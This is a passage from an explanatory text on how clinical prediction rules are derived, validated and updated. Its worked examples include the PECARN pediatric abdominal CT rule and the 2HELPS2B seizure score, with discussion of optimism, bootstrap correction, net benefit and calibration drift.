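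Cowley and colleagues describe three main stages: derivation, external validation and impact analysis. They treat internal validation as part of derivation. The table lists internal validation separately because it is easy to mistake for external validation.

| Stage | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Choose conditions and cut-offs using patients with known outcomes | That a short rule fits these patients | Whether it fits anyone else |
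| Internal validation | Split or resample the same records to imitate new patients | How much of the fit is luck | Faults that run through all the records, like the asthma pattern |
| External validation | Apply the finished rule, unchanged, to patients from another place, time or setting | How accurate it is for those patients | Whether doctors will follow it and patients will benefit |
| Impact study | Compare care with and without the rule | Whether using it improves care there | Whether it would do so in hospitals that work differently |

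How much a doctor should trust a rule depends on how thoroughly it has been tested. Cowley and colleagues advise against using a rule that has not been tested externally, except perhaps one meant for a single setting. If a rule has worked in one similar setting, doctors may use it cautiously on similar patients. If it has worked in several varied settings, they can be confident of its accuracy. It should also pass an impact study before it directs treatment.

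### A rule for injured children

A child who has been in a car crash may have a torn spleen or bowel that isn't visible from outside. A CT scan usually shows the injury, but the radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer. UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024) estimates one cancer for every 500 abdominal scans in children under five, and one for every 600 in adolescents.

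The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments, looked for a rule to identify children who could safely go without a scan. Holmes, Lillis and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying children at very low risk of clinically important blunt abdominal injuries*, derived it from 12,044 children at 20 departments. They used recursive partitioning, the method behind the ankle rule. A child is at very low risk if none of these seven findings is present, in descending order of importance:

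1. Marks of injury on the wall of the abdomen, such as a bruise from a seat belt.
2. A score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15.
3. Tenderness of the abdomen.
4. Marks of injury on the chest wall.
5. Abdominal pain.
6. Absent or decreased breath sounds.
7. Vomiting since the injury.

The researchers counted an abdominal injury as a case only if the child received what they call acute intervention, which means surgery, a procedure to block a bleeding vessel, a blood transfusion, or at least two nights of intravenous fluids. Of the 761 children with an abdominal injury, 203 met this definition. The rule flagged 197 of these 203, a sensitivity of 97%, and cleared 5,028 of the 11,841 children who did not receive acute intervention, a specificity of 42.5%.

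The negative predictive value was 99.9%, because only six of the 5,034 cleared children had an injury that needed treatment. But fewer than 2% of all the children had such an injury, so even clearing every child would have given a value of 98.3%. Holmes and colleagues concluded that their rule needed external validation before anyone used it in practice.

### Optimism

A rule nearly always performs better on the patients used to build it than on new ones, and statisticians call the difference optimism. It arises because searching for the best conditions also picks up coincidences in the original patients' data, and testing more combinations picks up more of them.

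In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) built several models from the PECARN records of 7,985 children and tested them on the records of the other 4,059.

| Model | Sensitivity, building → testing | Specificity, building → testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 89% → 90% | 59% → 58% |
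| RuleFit | 95% → 97% | 47% → 33% |
| CART rule list | 94% → 91% | 29% → 28% |
| CART decision tree | 95% → 84% | 58% → 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% → 71% | 70% → 68% |
| Published PECARN rule | 98% → 94% | 43% → 41% |

Anyone choosing a model by its results on the data used to build it would have picked the random forest, which then missed more than a quarter of the injured children in the test. Only 70 of the test children had an injury that needed treatment, so a change of a few points could be chance, but a fall of 27 points is too large to be. RuleFit kept its sensitivity but lost 14 points of specificity, so it was less steady than it looks from the first column.

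The PECARN team derived the published rule from all 12,044 children, so neither part of the data was an independent test. The rule's fall from 98% to 94% therefore does not reflect the same kind of optimism. The percentages imply that four of the six children it missed happened to be in the smaller part.

### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

Splitting the records is simple but wasteful, since Kornblith and colleagues had only 133 of the 203 injured children left to learn from. Cowley and colleagues recommend cross-validation or the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap uses every patient for building and then estimates the optimism:

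1. Build the rule on all the patients and measure its performance on them. Suppose the AUC is 0.85.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these patients at random, putting each one back after drawing. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Build a new rule on this resample. Measure it on the resample (say 0.87) and on the original patients (say 0.81). The optimism for this resample is 0.06.
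4. Repeat this a few hundred times and average the results. If the average optimism is 0.05, the corrected AUC is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

The third step has to repeat everything the researchers did to get their rule, including the search for conditions and cut-offs. A common shortcut keeps the chosen conditions and only recalculates the risks or weights, which leaves most of the optimism undetected.

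Suppose researchers have 200 patients, half of them ill, and 100 findings that are no more informative than coin tosses. By luck, the best of the 100 will classify about 60% of these patients correctly, though it would be right for only 50% of new ones. If the researchers keep that finding and test it alone in each resample, it will score about 60% on both the resamples and the original patients, so the bootstrap estimate of optimism will be about zero.

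If researchers search all 100 findings again in each resample, the best finding scores about 64% on that resample but only about 57% on the original patients. The estimated optimism is therefore seven percentage points, and subtracting it lowers the accuracy estimate to 53%. This is still slightly too high, but much closer to the true accuracy.

A bootstrap should also choose the cut-offs again in each resample. The Dutch rules for intensive care use "urea at least 12.1" because an algorithm found that 12.1 worked well in those records. In a resample it might have chosen 11.4 or 13. A bootstrap that keeps the cut-off at 12.1 treats a value chosen to fit the original records as if it had been set in advance.

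Each resample tends to produce a somewhat different rule, so the corrected figure describes the method of building rules, not the particular rule the researchers publish. It also doesn't measure performance at hospitals outside the data.

Developers can limit optimism by considering fewer candidate findings. Cowley and colleagues suggest at least ten patients with the outcome for every candidate, so the 203 injured children would support about 20. The Bayesian stroke list falls far short of that, with 1,786 strokes and about 2,200 candidate conditions. Its preference for short lists gives some protection, but having so many candidates makes testing on new patients more important.

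### Changing the analyst's choices

Resampling varies the patients but not the analyst's decisions, such as how to handle blank entries, which findings to merge and which algorithm to run. Another competent analyst might have decided differently. Kornblith and colleagues used the PCS (predictability, computability, stability) framework to check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to such decisions.

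The researchers varied the learning algorithm and some of the data preparation. For instance, they entered the coma score as a number and with different cut-offs, which made little difference. To find out how much a model relied on each finding, they shuffled that finding's values among the patients and measured how much the errors increased. Marks on the abdominal wall, a coma score below 14, and abdominal tenderness mattered most and appeared most often across the models.

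They then tested the full rule and a version that used only these three on 2,188 children from 14 trauma centres outside PECARN. Both versions identified 60 of the 62 children with injuries that needed treatment (96.8%), and the paper reports a specificity of 44% for both.

The equal specificities are hard to believe. Because the conditions are joined by "or", the seven-finding rule could match the shorter one only if every uninjured child with pain, vomiting or a chest finding also had one of the shorter rule's findings. The same paper reports that the four extra findings substantially reduce specificity. The shorter rule therefore probably cleared more children than the reported 44%.

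Equal sensitivity in the outside data is not enough to justify dropping the four extra findings. In the PECARN data, the short version caught 186 injured children, 11 fewer than the full rule, and Kornblith and colleagues call its sensitivity there unacceptably low. At the same rate, the short version would have missed about three more of the 62 injured children in the outside data than the full rule did, but it missed no more. That could be due to chance or to a difference between the two groups of children. With only 62 injured children, the observed sensitivity of 96.8% is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 89%.

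The analysis did not vary how the researchers cleaned the data, although doing so is also part of PCS. Rewolinski and Yu (2025) varied the cleaning in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, using a different PECARN dataset, on children with head injuries. They gave students in a graduate statistics class the raw records of more than 43,000 patients, with the same instructions and advice from an emergency doctor, and compared the datasets that 19 of the students produced.

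The students had to deal with entries such as a coma score that did not equal the sum of its three parts. Some dropped nearly a third of the patients, and others kept less than a fifth of the variables. Rewolinski and Yu then applied one fixed rule for ordering head scans to all 19 versions of the data. The highest rate of missed injuries (0.38%) was more than seven times the lowest (0.05%). It is unclear from the paper what these rates are percentages of, so the ratio is more informative than the rates. The variation among students was about as large as the variation from bootstrapping a single student's data.

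Students may make odder choices than professional analysts, and a few extreme versions account for part of the spread. Even so, an interval that accounts only for how patients were sampled can be much too narrow. Rewolinski and Yu note that the PECARN team published its head-injury data but not its cleaning code, so outsiders cannot check its data-cleaning decisions.

### Testing the finished rule on new children

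The abdominal rule's main external test ran from December 2016 to September 2021 at six American children's emergency departments. Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, published the plan before the results were known. Several features of the plan make the test hard to fudge:

- The clinician recorded the seven findings before knowing the CT result, so the scan could not influence what counted as tender.
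- The study enrolled eligible children whether or not they had a scan. Staff contacted the families of those who went home, and searched medical records when they could not reach them, to find injuries that the hospital had missed.
- The researchers set the pass marks in advance. Sensitivity had to be at least 95%, and the lower limit for the negative predictive value had to be above 99.5%.

*PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 7,542 children. The rule flagged all 145 children who had injuries that needed treatment and cleared 3,488 of the others. These counts give a specificity of about 47%, slightly better than in the original study.

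This is strong evidence that the rule is accurate in hospitals like these. James Holmes and Nathan Kuppermann led the derivation and the validation, so the test was not independent, but the advance plan left them little room to favour their own rule. A bigger limit is that doctors decided which children to scan. A child with a small tear that healed by itself could have gone home undiagnosed, so the result applies only to injuries that need treatment.

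The study also excluded children whose doctors strongly suspected abuse and those who arrived more than 24 hours after the injury, so the rule's perfect score is not evidence of how it performs in these children. All six hospitals were major trauma centres for children, and the study does not show whether the rule works as well elsewhere.

### How many patients are enough?

The rule may still miss some ill patients even though it caught 145 out of 145. If another rule misses 3% of ill patients, the chance that it misses none of 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A study that finds no misses among 100 ill patients can therefore exclude a miss rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

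By the general "rule of three", after no misses among n ill patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.) For the abdominal rule, 3/145 is 2.1%, which matches the lower limit of 98.0% that Holmes and colleagues give for its sensitivity. The same study tested a head-injury rule for children under two. It caught all 42 serious injuries, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 7%.

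Only ill patients count towards this limit on sensitivity. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 300 injured children, which at the rate in this study would mean enrolling more than 15,000 children. For a cleared child, the chance of an injury that needs treatment is probably below 3 in 3,488, or less than one in a thousand. Parents will care more about that figure, but it depends on how common injuries are among the children who come in.

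Cowley and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome for an external validation, and preferably 200. The outside data that Kornblith and colleagues used had 62, and the 2024 study had 145. Ugalde and colleagues calculated that 55 injured children would be enough to test their 95% pass mark for sensitivity, because a rule that truly catches 98% would then pass nine times in ten. But with 55, a rule that catches only 93% would also pass about one time in four. They enrolled more injured children than that, which made it less likely that such a rule would pass.

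### Checking the rules one at a time

A rule list gives a risk for each of several definite groups of patients, so researchers can check every line separately. They cannot do this with a neural network, which has no lines to check. In this invented example, a three-line list has been used on 2,000 patients at a new hospital:

| Line | Stated risk | Patients | Ill | Observed risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
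| 1 | 40% | 25 | 6 | 24% (9–45%) |
| 2 | 15% | 400 | 88 | 22% (18–26%) |
| Everyone else | 2% | 1,575 | 32 | 2.0% (1.4–2.9%) |

Line 1 has the largest gap, but with only 25 patients it could easily be due to chance. Line 2 has a real fault, because its interval excludes 15%, and it needs a new risk estimate. A doctor can still trust the last line. Most patients fall under that line, so a single calibration figure for the whole list would be close to its good result and could hide the fault in line 2.

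The abdominal rule gave a similar result when Kornblith and colleagues applied it to the outside data as an ordered list. The risk still fell from each line to the next, so the list ranked children correctly. But the risks were consistently higher than in the PECARN data, so the list's stated risks were too low for these children.

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as well calibrated, based on its Brier score of 0.026. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting an injury as 1 and no injury as 0, so lower is better. But 2.8% of these children had an injury that needed treatment, and predicting a 2.8% risk for every child would have scored 0.0275. When an outcome is this rare, almost any model that predicts low risks gets a good Brier score, so the line-by-line comparison is more informative.

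It also matters which conditions a patient meets, and how many. Suppose a ten-year-old boy has abdominal pain and has vomited once after a high-speed crash, but his abdomen is not tender and he has no other findings. The rule flags him, just as it would flag an unconscious child with a seat-belt bruise. SGEM (2025), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine research, uses a similar case to discuss Arnold and colleagues' further analysis of the 7,542 children.

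Of the 1,639 children with exactly one finding, 21 (1.3%, 95% interval 0.8–2%) needed treatment. Of the 1,347 with two findings, 27 (2%, 1.3–2.9%) needed it. The other 97 children who needed treatment had three or more findings. No child whose only finding was pain, vomiting, tenderness or abnormal breath sounds needed treatment. A low coma score was the most important single finding.

SGEM concludes that a child with one or two findings does not necessarily need a scan. In its example, a boy goes home without a scan after doctors examine him several times and his pain seems to ease. This conclusion is reasonable, but some pairs of findings occurred in very few children. If 20 children had a certain pair and none needed treatment, the true risk could still be about 14%.

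This breakdown also helps prevent misuse of the rule. The rule flagged 58% of the children in the original study, while doctors there scanned only 43%. A hospital that scanned every flagged child could do more scans than before.

### Do two doctors find the same thing?

A condition such as "the abdomen is tender" is useful only if different clinicians agree on when it holds. Yen, Kuppermann and colleagues, in *Interobserver Agreement in the Clinical Assessment of Children With Blunt Abdominal Trauma*, had two clinicians examine each of 632 children from the original study within an hour of each other. Neither knew the other's findings or the CT result. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, the scale on which the ankle rule scored 0.56:

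kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement was 0.82 for a seat-belt bruise, 0.74 for tenderness, 0.71 for abdominal pain and 0.67 for vomiting. A finding was a candidate for the rule only if the lower confidence limit for its agreement was at least 0.4. Sixteen of the 23 findings passed. The seven that failed included flank tenderness, shortness of breath and abnormal sounds on listening to the chest. The final rule nevertheless includes "decreased breath sounds", which was presumably a separate and more specific entry on the form.

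When a finding is rare, a low kappa may show only that the study had too few cases to tell whether doctors were guessing. An unstable pelvis, for example, had a kappa of −0.01. Suppose each of the two doctors recorded it in six of the 632 children, but never in the same child. They would agree about 620 children, or 98.1%. Doctors who record a finding that rarely would also agree about 98.1% of children by chance, so kappa would be −0.01.

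Agreement on each finding does not show how often doctors agree on the rule's result. If two doctors disagree about tenderness in a child with a seat-belt bruise, the rule flags the child either way, but in a child with no other findings, the same disagreement decides whether the rule clears her. Ugalde and colleagues therefore planned to have a second clinician examine 680 children, measure kappa for the rule as a whole, and require a lower limit above 0.6.

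### What happens when a finding is missing

Every rule needs an instruction for handling missing values, and researchers should test the rule with that instruction in place. For example, a one-year-old cannot complain of abdominal pain, so the validation study of the abdominal rule recorded children under three as "preverbal" for that question. For these children, the rule in effect uses six findings.

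In their reanalysis, Kornblith and colleagues left out any finding that was missing for more than 5% of children and filled the remaining blanks with the median. For a yes-or-no sign that most children do not have, the median is "no", so a child with no entry for bruising is treated as having no bruise. This does little harm when there are few blanks.

A test can be meaningless if the records have many blanks. In *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to records from one Hong Kong hospital dating back to 2000. They report a specificity of 97.2%, against 42.5% in the original study. Fewer than 10% of the children had any of the rule's seven findings on record, compared with 58% in the original study.

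Tsang and colleagues suspect that doctors often did not record a mild bruise or a single episode of vomiting. The analysis then counted those children as having no findings, so the rule appeared to clear them. A doctor who asked all seven questions at the bedside would have flagged many more children. The study found no missed injuries, but only 13 children had an injury that needed treatment, so the true miss rate could be around 20%. Old records can be good enough for testing a rule based on blood tests, which a laboratory stores automatically, but are much less suitable when the rule depends on signs that a busy doctor may not note.

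### Is the rule better than no rule?

Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true positives (ill patients whom the rule flags) and false positives (well patients whom it flags), and n is the total number of patients. The threshold p is the risk at which treating and not treating seem equally good. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 2% accepts 98 unnecessary treatments for every two ill patients treated, so p/(1 − p) is 2/98. One missed case is then as bad as 49 false alarms, or 99 if the threshold is 1%.

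In the invented table near the start, 100 of the 1,000 patients were ill. The rule flagged 95 of them, along with 495 well patients. At a 2% threshold, the rule's net benefit is 0.095 − 0.495 × 2/98 = 0.085. Treating everyone catches all 100 ill patients but also treats 900 well ones, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.900 × 2/98 = 0.082.

| | 1% threshold | 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Use the rule | 0.090 | 0.085 |
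| Treat everyone | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of 2% risk, using the rule is better than treating everyone, by the equivalent of about three extra ill patients treated per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. At a threshold of 1%, treating everyone is better, because five of the 410 patients whom the rule clears are ill, which is 1.2%. A doctor who wants to treat anyone with a risk above 1% would therefore treat all 410 as well.

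By the same reasoning, a yes-or-no rule beats both treating everyone and treating nobody only if the threshold lies between the risk among cleared patients and the risk among flagged ones. In this example, that range is 1.2% to 16%. For the abdominal rule in the original study, it is 0.12% to 2.8%.

Someone still has to choose the threshold for scanning. For head scans, Rewolinski and Yu set it at 1 in 313, an estimate of the chance that a head CT will give a child cancer. A child is then scanned when the scan is more likely to find a serious injury than to cause cancer. The corresponding threshold for abdominal scans would be about 1 in 500, or 0.2%, which is within the rule's useful range. This approach treats a cancer decades later and an untreated injury now as equally bad, and not everyone would agree.

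Doctors in practice choose which children to scan, so it is fairer to compare the rule with their judgement than with scanning everybody or nobody. SGEM cites an analysis of the original PECARN study in which clinicians' suspicion of injury had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 78.7%. Per 1,000 children, the rule would catch about 2.4 more injuries than their suspicion but raise about 356 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each extra injury caught.

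If every flagged child got a scan, the rule would be better than clinicians' judgement at thresholds below about 0.7% and worse above that. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because its developers derived it from these same children. It also understates how often clinicians used scans, since about a third of the children they considered low risk had one anyway. Net benefit assumes that clinicians act on the result, and only an impact study can show whether they do.

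### Reporting standards

Readers can judge these tests only if researchers report them. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression, and it applies to both rule lists and neural networks. Researchers should report, among other things, where the patients came from, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals. The checklist sets no minimum standard for the study itself, so a paper can comply fully even if the study it reports is poor.

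PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study is sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Assessing the two separately makes sense because a badly built rule can still pass a fair test, and a flawed test can make even a carefully built rule look better than it is.

Many validation studies have lacked basic information about how they differed from the original study. In a review of 96 external validations, 71 did not make clear whether the setting, entry criteria, findings or outcome had changed, and only 17 covered all four. Only 21 set out the two groups' ages, sexes, findings and outcomes side by side, which is the easiest way for a reader to see whether a rule was tested on different patients or on patients much like the original ones. Kornblith and colleagues did provide this comparison. In their external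 validation, 46% of the children had been in motor vehicle collisions, against 32% in the PECARN data, and injuries that needed treatment were more common (2.8% against 1.7%).

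## Does a rule hold up in other hospitals and other groups of patients?

The PECARN abdominal rule caught every injury that needed treatment at the six hospitals that tested it, but many models perform much worse outside the hospitals where researchers developed them. An unchanged rule can perform worse because a new hospital may see different kinds of patients or fewer who are ill, its staff may record the same finding differently, or treatment may have improved since the rule appeared.

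### How an unchanged rule can fail

A change in how common the illness is does its damage by simple arithmetic. The invented rule in the 1,000-patient table near the start had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. There, 10% of patients were ill, and so were 16% of those it flagged. Suppose a general practice adopts the rule, and only 2% of its patients are ill:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
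|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 539 | 558 |
| Cleared | 1 | 441 | 442 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 19 of 558, or 3.4%. A doctor who scans every flagged patient orders about 28 needless scans for each ill patient found, compared with about five at the first hospital. A negative result is more reliable than before, since only one of the 442 cleared patients is ill.

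This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place, but they often change because the case mix differs too. In *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections*, Verbakel, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2013) tested a decision tree that flags a child if the clinician feels that something is wrong, or if the child is short of breath, has a temperature above 39.5°C, has diarrhoea, or is between 15 and 29 months old. Among 506 Dutch children seen by out-of-hours family doctors, 4% had a serious infection, and the tree caught 90% of those. It caught between 76% and 88% in two emergency departments where serious infection was somewhat more common, and 23% in a setting where more than a fifth of the children had a serious infection.

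Differences between patients are only part of the explanation. Some of the datasets had no entry for the clinician's gut feeling, so Verbakel and colleagues used a note that the child looked ill. They also used "respiratory distress" or a similar sign in place of shortness of breath. A doctor can be uneasy about a child who does not look ill, so using the child's appearance instead of gut feeling may have missed some children whom the original question would have caught.

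A rule developed in hospitals can also be less safe when family doctors use it. The Wells score sorts patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein into risk groups. Researchers developed it in hospital outpatients, and 3% of those in the low-risk group had a clot. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, cite a study in primary care in which the figure was 12%. They attribute the increase to differences in which patients doctors suspected of having a clot. It does not follow from the general idea that family doctors see milder illness.

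Measurement varies even when the question sounds simple. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes 2,407 women with ovarian tumours whom 40 clinicians examined at 19 hospitals. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that the clinicians with high figures had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A rule with the condition "uses hormonal therapy" would therefore pick out different women depending on who asked.

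More careful measurement can make a rule less accurate. Suppose researchers derived a rule from records in which nurses noted breathlessness only when it was severe. Another hospital trains its nurses to ask every patient whether they get breathless climbing stairs. Many more patients now meet the rule's condition, most of them with a milder problem, so the rule overestimates their risk.

A rule can also become less accurate as medicine changes. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed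 that EuroSCORE was increasingly overestimating risk.

Complex models drift too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that used 2003 hospital records from American veterans to build several models of kidney injury risk, including a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. Over the next nine years, all of them increasingly overestimated that risk.

A rule's predictions can become inaccurate because doctors act on them successfully. Suppose a rule gives one group of patients a 40% risk of a dangerous infection, and doctors respond with a drug that halves it. The hospital's records will then show a 20% risk. If an analyst lowers the rule's estimate to 20% and doctors give the drug only above 25%, they will stop giving it and the risk will return to 40%. Anyone updating a rule therefore needs to know how doctors have acted on it.

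### What happened to published heart models

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* measures how common such failures are. It covers 1,382 models for heart and circulation problems, published between 1990 and 2015 and listed in a registry at Tufts. A search in March 2017 found no external validation for 807 of them (58%). One version of EuroSCORE had been externally validated 94 times, with AUCs ranging from 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to 0.90.

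Loss here means the fall in AUC as a share of the original AUC's distance above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%. The median loss in the published validations was 11%. It was 4% when the new patients came from a later period or another place within the original study, 9% when they came from a different but similar population, and 17% when the two populations differed in clinically important ways.

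Models that were developed more carefully also lost less. On a short version of PROBAST, an earlier form of the PROBAST+AI checklist, 529 of 556 models had a high risk of bias, and their median loss was 12%. The median loss for the 20 models with a low risk was 0.9%. Twenty is a small number, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences, which suggests that much of the loss in new settings comes from flaws in how the models were developed.

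Published validations rarely report calibration in enough detail, so the Tufts team also ran 158 tests of their own, applying 108 of the models to patients from clinical trials. The median loss of discrimination was 30% in similar populations and 55% in dissimilar ones.

Part of that loss came from the mix of patients in the trials. A trial often admits only patients who resemble one another, which makes them hard to rank by risk. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the AUC that each model would have in the new patients if every risk it predicted were exactly right. Models for patients with a suspected or confirmed heart attack had a median AUC of 0.76 in their original data and 0.70 in the trials. The change in case mix alone would have lowered it to 0.71, so the models themselves had hardly got worse. For models that predict heart disease in the general population, the AUC fell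 from 0.77 to 0.63, and case mix explained about half of the fall.

Calibration was poor. The typical prediction was wrong by half the average risk, or five percentage points in a population where 10% have the outcome.

To find out whether errors of this size matter, the researchers calculated net benefit at three treatment thresholds: the average risk in the new population, half that risk and double it. They called a model harmful at a threshold if using it had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody, whichever was better. They then adjusted the models to the new patients and repeated the calculation.

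| Version of the model | Harmless at all three thresholds |
|---|---|
| As published | 22 of 132 tests (17%) |
| Intercept updated | 53 (40%) |
| Intercept and slope updated | 87 (66%) |

Most of the harm was at the outer thresholds. As with the abdominal rule, the threshold has to lie between the risk among cleared patients and the risk among flagged ones for a rule to avoid harm. The average risk lies between the two whenever flagged patients are ill more often than cleared ones. With a threshold of half the average risk, the cleared patients must have less than half the average risk, which is much harder to achieve. Many short rules are meant for decisions with low thresholds like this, such as who can safely go without a scan.

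These results are a warning about using published models without updating them, but they don't apply directly to rule lists. The researchers excluded decision trees, so the models were regression formulas. They chose trials based on availability, and trial patients are not typical. They also appear to have tested the updated models on the same patients they used for updating, which would make the results in the last two rows slightly too good. The "harm" was calculated, and nobody treated patients based on these predictions.

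### Updating a rule without rebuilding it

The intercept is the fixed number at the start of a formula, such as the −2.28 in the nausea score. Changing it moves every patient's risk in the same direction. If a hospital has better anti-sickness drugs, its analysts might lower the intercept by 0.7. A patient with all four findings would then have a risk of 61% instead of 76%, and a patient with none would have 5% instead of 9%.

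The slope multiplies the whole sum. A formula fitted too closely to its original patients gives risks that are too extreme, and a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%. With a slope of 0.6 and no other change, the 76% becomes 66% and the 9% becomes 20%. Neither adjustment changes the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same as long as the slope is positive.

Although a rule list has no intercept or slope, analysts can adjust it in closely equivalent ways. If illness is less common at the new hospital, they can multiply the odds on every line by the same number. Halving the odds in the stroke list would turn its top risk of 58.9% into 42% and its lowest risk of 4.6% into 2.4%. This needs little data because analysts use all the patients to estimate a single number.

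With more data, a hospital can correct each line separately. In the invented three-line list in the previous section, the second line gave a risk of 15%, but 88 of its 400 patients at the new hospital were ill, so the hospital can change that line to 22%. The first line gave a risk of 40%, and six of its 25 patients were ill. Those 25 patients are too few to justify replacing 40% with 24%. The hospital can instead treat the old figure as if it came from, say, 50 earlier patients, 20 of whom were ill. Adding the new patients gives 26 ill out of 75, or 35%.

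Changing a cut-off, a condition or the order of the lines moves patients from one group to another, so it makes a new rule that needs its own test. This is the only way to adjust a yes-or-no rule like the one for ankles, because it has no risk estimates to correct.

Because a rule list is easy to read, a hospital can update it by counting the patients who fall under each line, and a doctor can see what changed. But one department can easily update its printed card while another forgets to, and after a few years two hospitals may use the same name for lists that assign different risks.

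### 2HELPS2B, a learned score in other hospitals

Seriously ill patients can have seizures without any visible movement, and only an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, reveals them. Continuous recording needs scarce equipment and staff, so hospitals want to know whom to monitor and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM, the algorithm that searches for whole-number points, to learn a score from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals. They called it 2HELPS2B, as a reminder of its six items:

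- brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the start of a seizure (2 points)
- certain repeating patterns, mostly on one side of the brain (1 point)
- any repeating pattern faster than two per second, with one exception (1 point)
- extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern (1 point)
- isolated spikes or sharp waves (1 point)
- an earlier seizure, known or suspected (1 point)

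The computer chose the points, but a trained person still has to read the EEG and turn the waveform into findings.

In cross-validation, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7 percentage points. A regression with the same limits on its size and points had almost the same AUC but a calibration error of 8.9 percentage points. A regression without those limits used 21 findings and did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0 percentage points.

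In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues applied the unchanged score to 2,111 new patients at five American centres and one in Brussels.

| Score | Predicted risk | Original recordings | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
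| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0 points. Seizures were much more common in the new patients (22%) than in the original recordings (about 13%), but the risk at each score hardly changed, so more of the new patients must have had high scores. When the case mix shifts, a good model's predicted risks stay accurate even though the number of patients at each score changes.

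Struck and colleagues also calculated the score from the first hour of recording alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. Of those who scored 0, 3.1% had a seizure later, compared with 12.0% of those who scored 1 and 26.6% of those who scored 2 or more. The researchers recommend stopping after the first hour if the score is 0, recording for 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is higher.

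The test is good evidence, with some reservations. The researchers aimed for a calibration error below five points, but the interval around their result, 2.8 to 6.2, extends above that target. They took the data from existing records and treated any unrecorded finding as absent. Almost half the patients came from one hospital, Massachusetts General. Both studies included patients from Emory University, though not the same ones, and several of the score's developers also ran the test. The test did not include patients whose doctors never ordered an EEG.

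*Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports an AUC of 0.81 in a narrower group, compared with 0.65 for clinical facts without the EEG. Another seizure score, for patients with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), has performed less well in new groups of patients. *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* reports that it was right for 69% of patients in internal cross-validation. In European patients, *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* reports an AUC of only 0.62 for the basic version and 0.67 for a more detailed one.

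The difference may be because 2HELPS2B relies on EEG patterns with standard definitions, which trained readers identify fairly consistently. The patterns are also closely related to the seizures the score predicts. That would make the score less sensitive than most to who the patients are and how a hospital treats them, but two scores are too few to confirm this.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

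Developers with data from several hospitals can get an early idea of how a rule will travel. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend internal-external cross-validation. It works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each part of the data is a whole hospital. *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls* used it with five hospitals:

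1. Set one hospital aside and build the model on the other four.
2. Test it on the hospital that was set aside.
3. Repeat until each of the five has been the test hospital once.
4. Build the final model on all five.

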